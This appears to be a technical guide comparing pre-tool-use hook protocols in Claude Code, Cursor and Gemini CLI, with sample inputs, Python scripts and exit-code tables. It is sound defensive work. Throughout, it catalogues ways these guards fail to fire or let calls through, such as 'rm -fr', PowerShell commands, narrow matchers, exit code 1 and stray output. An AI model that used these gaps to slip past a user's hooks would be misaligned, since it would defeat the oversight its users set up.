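# Pre-tool-use hook protocols in coding agents: Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI compared

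## What a pre-tool-use hook is and when it runs

A pre-tool-use hook is a program, usually a short script, that a coding agent runs after its language model requests an action and before the action takes place. The hook receives a description of the request and can block it. A developer might use one to keep an agent from deleting directories or writing a password into source code. The user supplies the hook, and the model does not control whether it runs.

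Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI all offer pre-tool-use hooks. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026. Gemini CLI is Google's agent for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Each has its own hook protocol, the rules for what the script receives and how it must respond. The protocols share a design but differ in event names, field names and how they handle scripts that fail.

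### The agent loop

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that does these things for it.

Suppose a user asks for a fix to failing tests. The harness sends this message to the model with a list of tools, such as tools for running shell commands, reading files and editing files. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. For a shell command, the main argument is the command line. The harness checks whether the call may go ahead, sometimes by showing the user a permission prompt, then runs it and sends the output back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

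A pre-tool-use hook runs after a tool call is requested and before it is executed. At that point the call is only text describing an action, and nothing on disk has changed. A hook that runs later has much less power. Anthropic notes in its hooks guide that hooks that run after a tool call cannot undo it.

Claude Code calls this point `PreToolUse`. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, as it stood in late 2026, lists it as one of 33 events, which are named moments when the harness checks for hooks to run. `SessionStart` fires when a session begins or resumes, and `UserPromptSubmit` fires when the user sends a message. For each tool call, `PreToolUse` fires first, followed by `PermissionRequest` if the call needs a permission decision and by `PostToolUse` if the call succeeds. `Stop` fires when the model finishes responding. The same hooks fire for tool calls by subagents, the helper agents that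 a main agent starts for part of a job. Calls to the `EndConversation` tool are an exception and skip the hooks that run before and after a tool call.

Cursor's `preToolUse` event fires for every type of tool. Cursor's *Hooks* documentation page also lists narrower events for particular kinds of action: `beforeShellExecution`, `beforeReadFile` and `beforeMCPExecution`. The last covers calls to MCP servers, external programs that offer the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Gemini CLI has a single pre-tool-use event, `BeforeTool`.

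The agent waits while a pre-tool-use hook runs. According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, the program continues only when all matching hooks have finished. The wait makes blocking possible, but a slow script delays every call it applies to.

### How the harness and the script exchange data

The channels between harness and script are much older than language models. Any program on a Unix-like system has them:

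- Standard input is the stream from which a program reads the data that another program feeds it.
- Standard output is the stream to which a program writes its results.
- Standard error is a second output stream, which programs use for error messages and diagnostics.
- An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, where 0 by convention means success.
- JSON is a text format that represents data as named fields with values, such as `{"command": "npm test"}`.

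When a tool call triggers a hook, the harness starts the hook script and writes a JSON description of the call to its standard input. When the script ends, the harness checks its exit code and output. In all three products, exit code 2 blocks the call, and exit code 0 makes the harness look for a JSON answer on standard output.

The script can be in any programming language because the interface is only streams and numbers. One of Cursor's examples uses Python to inspect configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, before the agent applies them. It uses Python because each file can hold several documents, which would be hard to parse safely in a shell script.

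### One command from request to refusal

Anthropic documents the whole sequence for one shell command, `rm -rf /tmp/build`. The options `-r` and `-f` make `rm` delete a directory and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. Deleting a temporary build folder is routine, but the same command with a wrong path can erase a project.

To guard against it, the user adds an entry to a Claude Code settings file. The entry names the event (`PreToolUse`), a matcher (`Bash`, which is Claude Code's tool for shell commands), a further condition (`Bash(rm *)`) and the location of a script. The matcher is the pattern that selects which tool calls trigger the hook. Anthropic wrote its example script for the Bash shell. A Python version that does the same job looks like this:

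```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import json, sys

call = json.load(sys.stdin)

if "rm -rf" in call["tool_input"]["command"]:
    verdict = {
        "permissionDecision": "deny",
        "permissionDecisionReason": "This hook refuses rm -rf",
        "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    }
    print(json.dumps({"hookSpecificOutput": verdict}))
```

The script reads the JSON description of the call from standard input and searches the command in it for `rm -rf`. If it finds a match, it prints a JSON object containing the hook's decision on the call. Otherwise, it exits without printing anything.

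Now the model requests the command:

1. The `PreToolUse` event fires. Claude Code prepares a JSON description in which `tool_name` is `Bash` and `tool_input` holds the command, along with some other fields.
2. Claude Code compares the matcher with the tool name. Both are `Bash`, so the entry applies.
3. Claude Code tests the condition `Bash(rm *)` against the command. It fits, so the script starts. Had the model requested `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the matcher would still have fitted but the condition would not, and Claude Code would have skipped the script and saved the cost of starting a process.
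4. The script finds `rm -rf` and prints its decision, `deny`, with a reason.
5. Claude Code reads the decision, cancels the call and passes the reason to the model, which can then look for another way to do its job.

The directory `/tmp/build` is still there at the end.

A milder command such as `rm file.txt` also satisfies the condition, so the script starts, but its search finds nothing and it exits with code 0 and no output. This doesn't approve the call. Claude Code then checks its permission rules, which list what to allow, deny or ask about, and can still block the call or ask the user.

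The example script is crude. It ignores the path, so it blocks harmless deletions as well as destructive ones. It also matches only the exact string `rm -rf`, so it would allow `rm -fr /tmp/build`, which does the same thing as `rm -rf /tmp/build`. The protocol guarantees that the harness runs the check, but how well the check works depends on who wrote it.

Anthropic's guide shows a second way to block the same command, using two hooks on the `Bash` tool. One appends every command the model issues to a log file and exits with 0. The other exits with 2 when it finds `rm -rf`, and writes its reason to standard error instead of printing JSON. Claude Code runs the hooks at the same time and lets both finish, so the log also includes blocked commands, which never ran.

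### Why not just tell the model?

An easier way to discourage `rm -rf` is to write "never run `rm -rf`" in a file. Claude Code loads a user's project instructions from a text file named CLAUDE.md into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. Cursor has a similar feature called rules.

Such an instruction is text the model reads along with the user's request, the source code and the output of earlier commands. The model may not follow it, and how often it does has to be measured. With a hook, the harness runs a script whenever the event and filters match, regardless of what the model has read. Anthropic describes this as "deterministic control", in contrast to relying on the model to choose to do something.

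Scott Chacon, a GitHub co-founder whose company GitButler gave Cursor early feedback on its hooks, makes the same case in *Deep Dive into the new Cursor Hooks*. He describes hooks as programs that do the same thing each time, while a model can interpret a rule in any way at any time. In its forum announcement, Cursor called hooks "behavior shapers" and said rules were for adding context.

A hook's verdict isn't always deterministic, though. Claude Code and Cursor both accept hooks that prompt a second model to judge the call. The harness still runs such a hook every time, but the verdict again comes from a language model. The `if` condition from the walk-through can also be unreliable, because Claude Code has to parse a shell command to test it, and shell commands can be hard to parse. When parsing fails, Claude Code runs the hook regardless of the pattern. Anthropic calls the filter best-effort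 and recommends permission rules instead of a hook for a hard allow or deny.

The instruction file is still the natural place for preferences that a script can hardly check, such as whether a function has a sensible name or whether a change is larger than the task required. A hook suits the few rules that a program can check, for example by searching a command for a string, and that the user does not want to leave to the model.

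### Where the three systems came from

Claude Code was the first of the three agents to have hooks. Anthropic's *Changelog* dates their release to June 30, 2025, in version 1.0.38, less than six weeks after the product became generally available. On July 3 Anthropic added an optional time limit for each hook command, and on July 23 version 1.0.59 let hooks make permission decisions, including "ask", which asks the user to decide on the tool call.

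Cursor followed with hooks in version 1.7, which launched on Product Hunt on October 1, 2025, according to hunted.space. Its release note, *Agent Autocomplete, Hooks, and Team Rules*, labelled hooks a beta feature and suggested using them to audit the agent, block commands and redact secrets.

That first version had no general pre-tool-use event. Chacon lists six events, three of which fired before the agent ran a shell command, called an MCP server or read a file. File edits triggered an event only afterward, and the script's output had no effect. So a script could stop the agent from running `rm -rf`, but not stop its editing tool from overwriting a file. One user on Cursor's forum complained that this made the system feel "anemic". The later `preToolUse` event also fires for the tool that writes files, so a script can block those writes too.

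Google introduced hooks for Gemini CLI on January 28, 2026, and turned them on by default from version 0.26.0. The main example in the announcement, *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* (Palencia, Wotherspoon and Patel, 2026), is a `BeforeTool` script that guards against leaked credentials. The script searches the text the agent is about to write for patterns such as "password" or the format of an Amazon access key, and denies the call if it finds one. The model receives the reason and can correct itself, as in Claude Code.

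### The products at the end of 2026

Claude Code is still developing rapidly, so details of its hook protocol can go out of date within weeks. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party tracker, first recorded version 2.1.335 on December 3, 2026. Anthropic's notes for October 30 describe a change to hook conditions, which now match shell commands run through a second tool, Monitor, in the same way as `Bash` commands.

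SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The Cursor harness remains in use and now also powers SpaceX's terminal tool, which shares the new name, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The hook documentation still uses the name Cursor, and so does the protocol, which has a configuration file at `.cursor/hooks.json` and an input field called `cursor_version`. xAI's *Grok Build* page advertises hooks for the terminal tool as well. The shared harness makes a shared hook protocol likely but does not prove it.

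Gemini CLI has a successor but is still available to some users. On June 18, 2026, it stopped serving free users and subscribers to the consumer plans Google AI Pro and Ultra, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google directs them to its Antigravity products. Companies with a Standard or Enterprise subscription and users with paid API keys keep their access, as Virtualization Review's *Google moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as agent platform expands* (2026) reported in May. Google still supports Gemini CLI for these customers and gives them access to its latest models.

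Antigravity CLI, the terminal successor to Gemini CLI, also has hooks. AlternativeTo's *Google incites developers to switch from Gemini CLI* lists them among the features Google carried over, though the new program did not fully match the old one at launch. The event is now called `PreToolUse`, as in Claude Code. For the Antigravity agent available through the Gemini API, Google's *Agent hooks* calls it `pre_tool_execution`.

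Hooks may not work in every Antigravity product, either. In the forum thread *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks*, a user reported testing a hook script in mid-2026. It ran in the terminal program (version 1.1.10) but never in the editor (version 2.1.1) or the desktop app (version 2.5.0), whichever documented registration method the user tried. This is one person's test on one Mac, and later versions may behave differently. Anyone moving from the terminal program to the editor would do well to check first that a blocking hook still blocks.

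## What the script is told about a tool call

A hook can only evaluate a call using what the harness sends it. All three products send the tool's name and arguments, and each adds its own details about the session. `npm install` is a good test case because it is routinely used to download the packages a JavaScript project needs, but it can also bring malicious code onto a machine.

### The same command in three formats

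The samples below use the documented field names with invented values. Going by Anthropic's reference as of November 2026, a `PreToolUse` hook in Claude Code receives this for a `Bash` call:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "session_id": "s-41",
  "prompt_id": "p-9",
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "transcript_path": "/home/ana/.claude/projects/shop/s-41.jsonl",
  "permission_mode": "default",
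  "effort": { "level": "high" },
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_77",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {
    "command": "npm install",
    "description": "Install dependencies",
    "run_in_background": false
  }
}
```

In Cursor the tool is `Shell`. Cursor's page, as of September 2026, gives these fields for `preToolUse`:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "preToolUse",
  "conversation_id": "c-41",
  "generation_id": "g-9",
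  "cursor_version": "...",
  "user_email": "ana@example.com",
  "workspace_roots": ["/home/ana/shop"],
  "transcript_path": "/home/ana/transcripts/c-41",
  "model": "claude-opus-4-7-thinking-max",
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "tool_use_id": "t-77",
  "tool_name": "Shell",
  "tool_input": {
    "working_directory": "/home/ana/shop",
    "command": "npm install"
  },
  "agent_message": "Installing the packages"
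}
```

Gemini CLI's tool is `run_shell_command`. The outer fields here come from Google's hooks reference as of August 2026, and the arguments from Google's *Tools reference*:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "BeforeTool",
  "timestamp": "2026-08-26T09:15:00Z",
  "session_id": "s-41",
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "transcript_path": "/home/ana/transcripts/s-41.json",
  "tool_name": "run_shell_command",
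  "tool_input": {
    "command": "npm install",
    "description": "Install dependencies",
    "is_background": false
  }
}
```

Gemini CLI has weekly releases and had reached version 0.64.0 by mid-October, according to Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, so small details may have changed since.

Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI all put the command in `tool_input.command`, and published hooks rely on this. For example, the Gemini CLI hook in *syntext 1.1.1*, an open-source search tool whose code is on docs.rs, checks that the tool name is `run_shell_command` and then reads the command from that field.

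The model writes the `description` as one of the tool's arguments, and nothing ensures that a description such as "Install dependencies" matches the command. Cursor's `agent_message` looks like the same kind of text. A security check should therefore read the command and ignore these explanations.

### What the other fields are good for

The rest of the input shows where the call came from. A dash means the product's documentation lists no such field for its general pre-tool-use event.

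| Information | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | `session_id` | `conversation_id` | `session_id` |
| User's current request | `prompt_id` | `generation_id` | — |
| Working directory | `cwd` | `cwd`, `workspace_roots` | `cwd` |
| Conversation file | `transcript_path` | `transcript_path` | `transcript_path` |
| Permission mode | `permission_mode` | — | — |
| User's email | — | `user_email` | — |
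| Subagent | `agent_id`, `agent_type` | — | — |
| Model | — | `model`, `model_id`, `model_params` | — |
| Time | — | — | `timestamp` |

A hook script starts fresh for every call and keeps nothing in memory between calls. It can use the session ID to name a file and save data there for later calls in the same session. A team could use this to block `npm publish` until the tests have passed in that session. Claude Code's `prompt_id` also matches an ID in the product's monitoring data, so someone reviewing a blocked call can find the request that led to it.

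A script can't judge a command with a relative path, such as `rm -rf build`, without knowing the working directory. In Claude Code, `cwd` changes when the agent changes directory, while the environment variable `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` keeps pointing to the project where the session started. A script can compare the two to detect that the agent has left the project. In Gemini CLI, the script also needs to check the shell tool's optional `dir_path` argument, which Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* defines as the directory where the command runs. If it reads only `cwd`, it may check the wrong directory. In Cursor, the script needs to check the `working_directory` argument for the same reason.

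The transcript path is a weak basis for rules like "allow `git push` only if the user asked for it". Claude Code writes the transcript in the background, and Anthropic warns that the latest messages may still be missing when a hook runs. In Cursor, the field is null if the user has turned transcripts off.

A script can use the permission mode to be stricter when nobody is watching. It might block `npm install` in `bypassPermissions` mode but let the user decide at the normal prompt in `default` mode. Claude Code labels the `default` mode "Manual" on screen, but the script still receives `default`, so a check for `manual` never matches.

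Only Cursor sends the user's email address. A company could use it to let only release managers publish packages. The address belongs to the signed-in account and is null if Cursor has none, so such a rule needs to handle null. A hook that logs its whole input will also log the address.

Claude Code is the only one of the three that identifies the subagent behind a call, so a policy could limit a subagent of type `security-reviewer` to reading files. A script can tell whether a call came from a subagent by checking for `agent_id`. Checking for `agent_type` isn't enough, because it also appears when the user starts the whole session as a named agent. Cursor has a separate `subagentStart` event whose input includes the subagent's type, task and model. A hook on that event can stop a subagent from starting, but the documented `preToolUse` fields don't show which subagent made a later call.

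Only Cursor makes it easy to write a rule that depends on the model, such as one that keeps a cheap model away from production commands. Claude Code sends `PreToolUse` hooks the effort level but not the model name, and it sets no environment variable with the current model. Antigravity CLI, Google's successor to Gemini CLI, may give hooks more information about the model than Gemini CLI does. *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks* reports a test of Antigravity CLI in which the input included a `modelName` field.

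Scripts also get information from environment variables. A Claude Code hook inherits nearly all the variables of the program that started it. Gemini CLI runs hooks in what Google calls a "sanitized environment", with a few variables of its own, such as `GEMINI_PROJECT_DIR`. A script that reads an access token from the environment should therefore be tested in Gemini CLI before use.

### One event or several

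Claude Code and Gemini CLI use a single event for every tool, so a script that covers several tools must check `tool_name` first. The arguments differ by tool. Gemini CLI's `write_file` puts new text in `content`, while its `replace` tool puts it in `new_string`. The credential guard that Palencia and colleagues published checks `content` first and falls back to `new_string`. A script that read only `content` would miss a password that the agent adds by editing an existing file.

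Cursor's three narrower events each have an input layout of their own:

- `beforeShellExecution` supplies `command`, `cwd` and a `sandbox` flag. The command is at the top level, not inside `tool_input`.
- `beforeMCPExecution` supplies the tool's name, its arguments and details of the MCP server. The arguments arrive as a string of JSON, which the script has to parse a second time.
- `beforeReadFile` supplies the file's path, its full contents and a list of the attachments to the user's prompt.

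Using one script for all of these is risky. In `beforeShellExecution`, `command` is the command the agent wants to run. In `beforeMCPExecution`, `command` is the command that launches the MCP server. A script that searched `command` for dangerous text in both events would check the wrong thing in `beforeMCPExecution`.

Cursor's `beforeReadFile` hook receives the file's contents, which helps protect secrets. The hook can search the text for a private key and refuse the read before the model sees any of it, whatever the file's name. A Claude Code hook on the `Read` tool gets only the path and the range of lines. It can block `.env` by name, but to find a key in a file whose name doesn't suggest one, it has to open the file itself, and the file could change between that check and the agent's read.

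### Which calls start the script

Before any of this input reaches a script, the harness decides whether the script should run at all. Claude Code interprets the matcher in one of three ways, depending on the characters in it:

1. A missing or empty matcher, or `*`, selects every tool call.
2. A matcher with only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, spaces, commas and vertical bars is an exact name or a list of exact names. `Edit|Write` selects those two tools and no others.
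3. Any other character turns the matcher into a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. It is unanchored, meaning that it can match anywhere in the tool's name.

Adding a few characters to a hook's matcher can change which tools the hook covers. `Edit` selects one tool, but `Edit.*` also selects `NotebookEdit`, because that name contains "Edit". `^Edit$` selects only `Edit`, because `^` and `$` mark the beginning and end of the name.

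Claude Code next tests the `if` condition. For a shell call, it checks each command in the chain, so `Bash(git *)` matches `npm test && git push`. It also checks commands inside `$(...)`, which the shell runs first, so `Bash(rm *)` matches `echo $(rm -rf /)`. When a pattern specifies more than the command's name, Claude Code runs the hook on any command that contains `$(...)`. For example, `Bash(git push *)` starts the script even for `echo $(date)`. The filter tends to run the script too often, which takes extra time but keeps the guard in place.

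Other parts of the `if` syntax can make a hook run too rarely. `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` directory directly inside the working directory. To cover every package's `src` in a repository with several packages, the pattern has to be `Edit(**/src/**)`. A hook with the matcher `Bash` also never runs if its condition names Monitor, because since version 2.1.314 Claude Code has presented the Monitor tool's shell commands to such hooks as `Bash` calls.

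Cursor compares the `preToolUse` matcher with the type of tool, such as `Shell`, `Read` or `Write`, and the `beforeShellExecution` matcher with the full text of the command. Cursor's example, `curl|wget|nc`, starts a script when a command contains the name of any of three network programs. It also starts the script for `rsync`, because that name contains `nc`. An unnecessary run does little harm, but a matcher that is too narrow can keep the script from running when it is needed. For example, a script with the matcher `rm -rf` would never start for `rm -fr`. It is safer to keep the matcher broad and put the careful check in the script.

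Gemini CLI matches `BeforeTool` hooks by comparing a regular expression, such as `write_file|replace` or `read_.*`, with the tool's name. The documented hook settings include no filter for arguments, so a script that guards against `npm install` has to run for every shell command and check the command's text itself.

A Claude Code hook that matches only `Bash` never runs on a Windows machine without Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell for Windows. Claude Code doesn't offer the `Bash` tool on those machines, but it has a separate `PowerShell` tool for Windows' own command language. Anthropic recommends the matcher `Bash|PowerShell`. An `if` condition can name only one tool, so a hook with conditions needs two entries to cover both tools.

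Gemini CLI keeps the name `run_shell_command` on Windows, so the matcher still works. But the tool runs PowerShell there, and a script that searches only for `rm -rf` will miss `Remove-Item -Recurse`, which deletes a directory and its contents. Mistral warns that a guard on `bash` alone doesn't cover background commands, which its agent starts through a tool called `process_start`.

### File paths

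A rule that protects a directory has to recognise it however the model writes the path. For the `Read`, `Write` and `Edit` tools, Claude Code expands relative paths and the `~` shorthand for the home directory before any hook runs, so `file_path` is always absolute. The model can't get around the rule by writing `../secrets/key.txt` instead of the full path. In a shell command, though, the path is still whatever the model typed.

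Gemini CLI passes the script what Google calls the "raw arguments generated by the model". A sample input in Google's *Hooks on Gemini CLI* gives the file path as just `test.txt`, so the script has to work out the full path itself. Cursor documents an absolute path for `beforeReadFile` but not for file tools in `preToolUse`.

On Windows, Claude Code gives the hook paths with backslashes, such as `C:\project\src\index.ts`, even when the hook runs in Git Bash, which displays paths with forward slashes. A script that blocks writes by searching the path for `/src/` finds no match, so the write goes ahead.

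A few lines of Python deal with both problems, assuming that relative paths start from `cwd`:

```python
import os

raw = os.path.expanduser(call["tool_input"]["file_path"])
full = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(call["cwd"], raw))
protected = "/secrets/" in full.replace("\\", "/")
```

The first line after the import expands `~`. The next builds the full path, and `realpath` also follows symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Without that step, a link named `notes` could lead into the protected directory undetected. The last line converts backslashes before searching. `join` leaves an absolute path unchanged, so the same code also works for Claude Code's file tools.

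### MCP servers

MCP tools come from outside the product, so their names depend on how the user has set up each server. In Claude Code, the `create_entities` tool of a server called `memory` appears as `mcp__memory__create_entities`. To cover the whole server, the matcher must be `mcp__memory__.*`. Claude Code treats `mcp__memory` as an exact name because it contains only plain-name characters, and since no tool has that name, the hook never runs.

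Plugins also change tool names. If a plugin called `my-plugin` includes a server called `db`, the server's `query` tool becomes `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_db__query`. A matcher for `mcp__db__.*` misses it, so moving a server into a plugin can stop an existing guard from running.

Gemini CLI puts single underscores between the parts, as in `mcp_memory_create_entities`. This format is harder to parse because `mcp_my_db_query` could be the tool `db_query` on a server called `my`, or the tool `query` on a server called `my_db`. The input also has an optional `mcp_context` field with further details about the MCP tool.

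Cursor's `preToolUse` matcher checks `MCP:` followed by the tool's name, without the server, so it can't distinguish between `delete` tools on two different servers. A rule about one server belongs in `beforeMCPExecution`, which supplies `mcp_server_name`, the server's key in the user's `mcp.json`. The input also includes the address of a remote server or the launch command of a local one. Cursor advises against identifying a server by its launch command, because the command can differ between installations. For hooks that allow unrecognised calls by default, Cursor recommends denying calls with a missing or unexpected server name.

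Whoever writes a project's configuration can call any server `github`, so the name alone doesn't identify the server. Since version 2.1.274, Claude Code has sent an `mcp_server` object with the server's name and its `source`, which is where the server was defined (the user's settings, the project, a plugin or somewhere else). Anthropic recommends basing trust on the source, not on the name or the tool's prefix. A policy could then allow a `github` server from the user's settings and refuse one defined in a downloaded repository. Cursor has no documented equivalent, though a script can check a remote server's address against a list of approved ones.

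### Finding a guard that never runs

A matcher that matches nothing produces no error, so the user may not notice the problem for months. The harness skips the hook, as it would any hook that doesn't apply to the call, and the call continues to the normal permission check.

Google suggests testing a hook by saving a sample input to a file and feeding it to the script by hand. This quickly finds mistakes in the script, but it bypasses the matcher and tests only the slashes and tool names that the author expected. Claude Code's `/hooks` menu also doesn't show whether a matcher fits anything. It lists the configured hooks, which confirms only that Claude Code has loaded the settings.

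A logging hook is more informative. Google's *Writing hooks for Gemini CLI* begins with one that uses the matcher `*` and writes each tool's name to a file after the tool runs. In all three products, a hook can also log before the call, and logging the full input shows the real paths and server names. Cursor has an output channel that shows which hooks ran. After that, the surest test is to ask the agent to take the forbidden action in a throwaway project, on every operating system the team uses, and see whether the hook stops it.

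## How the script answers with exit codes and JSON

A script can respond to the harness with an exit code or a JSON object. An exit code is enough to block a call or let it pass. For more options, such as approving the call or having the harness prompt the user, the script can exit with 0 and print a JSON object.

A script can't prompt the user directly. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code runs hook scripts without terminal access, so trying to show a yes-or-no question there will fail. The script has to return a decision that makes Claude Code show the question.

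### Exit codes

This script uses exit code 2 to block `npm install` in Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI:

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import json, sys

call = json.load(sys.stdin)

if "npm install" in call["tool_input"]["command"]:
    print("Use npm ci instead", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The suggested replacement, `npm ci`, installs the exact package versions recorded in the project's lock file. In Claude Code the model receives the text from standard error as the tool's error message, after a prefix that names the event, the tool and the hook:

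```text
PreToolUse:Bash hook error: [/home/ana/no-install.py]: Use npm ci instead
```

Gemini CLI also sends standard error to the model as the reason, and the turn continues. Cursor documents exit code 2 as equivalent to a JSON denial but doesn't say where the text on standard error goes, so a Cursor hook should use JSON to return a reason.

If the command is harmless, the script above exits with code 0. Claude Code passes standard error to the model only when the hook blocks, so any warning the script wrote there would not reach the model.

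All three products treat any exit code other than 0 or 2 as a fault in the hook, and by default they let the call go ahead. This includes 1, which most Unix programs return on failure and Python returns after an uncaught error. A script that tries to refuse a call with `sys.exit(1)` therefore doesn't block it by default.

Even some of the vendors' own examples use the wrong exit code. A sample script in Google's best-practices guide exits with 1 if its input isn't valid JSON or doesn't name a tool. Gemini CLI treats that as a warning and runs the unchecked call. Anthropic's documentation from July 2025 has a Python example with the same flaw. This doesn't matter much in a demonstration, but a script that enforces a policy should exit with 2 when its input is invalid.

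A shell script normally exits with the code of the last command it ran. If a hook runs a policy check that exits with 2 and then successfully uploads usage statistics, the hook returns 0 and the refusal is lost. Anthropic recommends writing `|| exit $?` after the check, so that if the check fails, the script stops immediately and returns the check's exit code.

Under `set -e`, a shell script stops at the first failing command and exits with that command's code. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which ends the hook without blocking the call. It returns 2 when it can't read a file, which blocks the call by accident.

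### When the exit code and the output disagree

Every script ends with an exit code, and it may print something as well. Anthropic's reference, as of November 2026, gives Claude Code's response to each combination. For `PreToolUse` it comes to this:

| Standard output | Exit 0 | Exit 2 | Any other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Claude Code follows the JSON | Claude Code blocks the call, whatever the JSON contains | Claude Code follows the JSON and ignores the code |
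| Invalid JSON | The call goes ahead, and the user sees an error notice | Claude Code blocks the call and gives standard error as the reason | The call goes ahead, and the user sees an error notice |
| Plain text or nothing | The call goes ahead | Claude Code blocks the call and gives standard error as the reason | The call goes ahead, and the user sees the first line of standard error |

"Goes ahead" means the call continues to the permission check, which can still stop it. JSON counts as invalid if it doesn't parse or if its fields don't fit the format Claude Code expects. The `onFailure` setting can make a faulty hook block the call instead. This changes both cells for invalid JSON without exit code 2 and the other two cells in the last column.

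Two of the cells are surprising. Take a hook that approves commands on a list and then looks for passwords in them:

```python
print(json.dumps(approval))     # permissionDecision: "allow"

if contains_password(command):
    sys.exit(2)
```

If the script prints "allow" but then exits with code 2 because the command contains a password, Claude Code blocks the call. The exit code overrides the earlier approval, which is safer than the reverse.

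In its July 2026 guide, Anthropic said that Claude Code ignores JSON when a hook exits with 2. According to its newer reference, Claude Code does read the JSON fields, but they can't lift the block. hookwatch's *Hook Stdout Schema Reference* (2026), a third-party document based partly on tests in March, recorded that some versions already parsed the JSON, which was then considered a bug. The call is blocked under either description, so the difference matters only for the other fields, such as the reason. If the JSON contains a denial, the model now gets the reason from the JSON instead of from standard error.

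Suppose `contains_password` has a bug and crashes. Python still delivers the text the script has already printed, so Claude Code receives a valid approval and exit code 1. It ignores the exit code and follows the JSON. The command can then run without a permission prompt, even though the password check never finished. The simple fix is to print the approval only after every check has passed.

Under the same rule, a script that prints "deny" and then crashes while writing to its log still blocks the call in Claude Code. According to their documentation, Cursor and Gemini CLI would let that call through, because they treat every exit code other than 0 and 2 as a failed hook. In March 2026, hookwatch listed JSON as unread on those codes in Claude Code, so older versions may also let the call through.

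### Stray text and late answers

Printing extra text alongside the JSON is a common mistake, covered by the bottom left cell of the table. Claude Code recognises JSON only if standard output contains a single JSON object and nothing else apart from white space. If a script prints "checking command..." before its denial, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text. With exit code 0, that counts as a success without a decision, so the call goes ahead and no error notice appears. The extra text can also come from a shell profile, the file of commands that a shell runs when it starts.

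Gemini CLI is just as strict. Google warns that a single `echo` before the JSON breaks parsing. Gemini CLI then allows the tool call and shows the user the whole output as a message, so the mistake is at least visible. In both products, debugging text belongs on standard error.

Anthropic advises using either exit codes or JSON in a given hook, not both. But if a script prints its denial as JSON, writes the same reason to standard error and exits with 2, Claude Code blocks the call even if stray text has made the JSON invalid.

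Claude Code stops reading output soon after the script's own process ends, so a denial from a background process that is still running has no effect. If a script prints an approval and then starts a background process that keeps standard output open, Claude Code treats the output as unreliable and blocks the call, even though the script approved it. Redirecting the background process's output elsewhere avoids this.

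### One denial in three formats

To deny `npm install` with JSON, a Claude Code hook prints:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Use npm ci instead"
  }
}
```

A `preToolUse` hook in Cursor prints:

```json
{
  "permission": "deny",
  "user_message": "A team hook blocked npm install",
  "agent_message": "Use npm ci instead"
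}
```

A `BeforeTool` hook in Gemini CLI prints:

```json
{
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "Use npm ci instead"
}
```

Claude Code nests the decision because its output fields vary by event, and `hookEventName` identifies the event they belong to. Its possible values are `allow`, `deny`, `ask` and `defer`, which pauses a run that another program controls so that the program can collect an answer and resume the run later. Cursor's format also permits `ask` on `preToolUse`, but Cursor enforces only `allow` and `deny` there. Gemini CLI accepts `allow` and `deny`, with `block` as another name for `deny`.

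### Who reads the message

A hook's message may go to the model, to the user or only to a log file. The right wording depends on which.

| Field | Product | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| `permissionDecisionReason` with `deny` | Claude Code | The model |
| `permissionDecisionReason` with `ask` | Claude Code | The user, in the permission prompt |
| `permissionDecisionReason` with `allow` or `defer` | Claude Code | Only someone who reads the debug log |
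| `user_message` | Cursor | The user |
| `agent_message` | Cursor | The model |
| `reason` with `deny` | Gemini CLI | The model, as a tool error |
| `systemMessage` | Claude Code, Gemini CLI | The user |

When a hook blocks a command, the reason it sends to the model works best if it includes an alternative. If the reason is only "Not allowed", the model's next attempt may be another command that the hook has to block. Anthropic's example from July 2025 blocks the search command `grep` and recommends the faster `rg` in the same sentence.

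When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to answer an `ask`. If Claude Code then denies the call, the model receives the reason that was meant for the user. A reason such as "Check with Ana before approving" wouldn't help the model much.

Of the three, only Cursor has separate denial messages for the user and the model. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a hook can get a similar result by adding `systemMessage` to its denial. Cursor's narrower `beforeReadFile` event has no documented `agent_message`, so a hook that blocks a file read can explain the denial to the user but not to the model.

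Claude Code hooks can also send the model information without blocking anything. A `PreToolUse` hook might put "The deployment target is production" in the `additionalContext` field, and the model reads it next to the tool's result. hookwatch dates this field to version 2.1.9. The field must be inside `hookSpecificOutput`, because Claude Code silently ignores it at the top level.

Anthropic recommends writing such notes as facts, because text that sounds like a system command can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection (attempts to control a model through text it reads). The model may then report the note to the user instead of using it. If a note exceeds 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model the path and a preview of at most 2,000 characters. The model may never open the file, so a note with essential information has to stay within the 10,000-character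 limit.

### Claude Code's older format

Claude Code hooks written in the first weeks after Anthropic added the feature look different. In July 2025, a `PreToolUse` hook answered with two fields at the top level:

```json
{
  "decision": "block",
  "reason": "Use npm ci instead"
}
```

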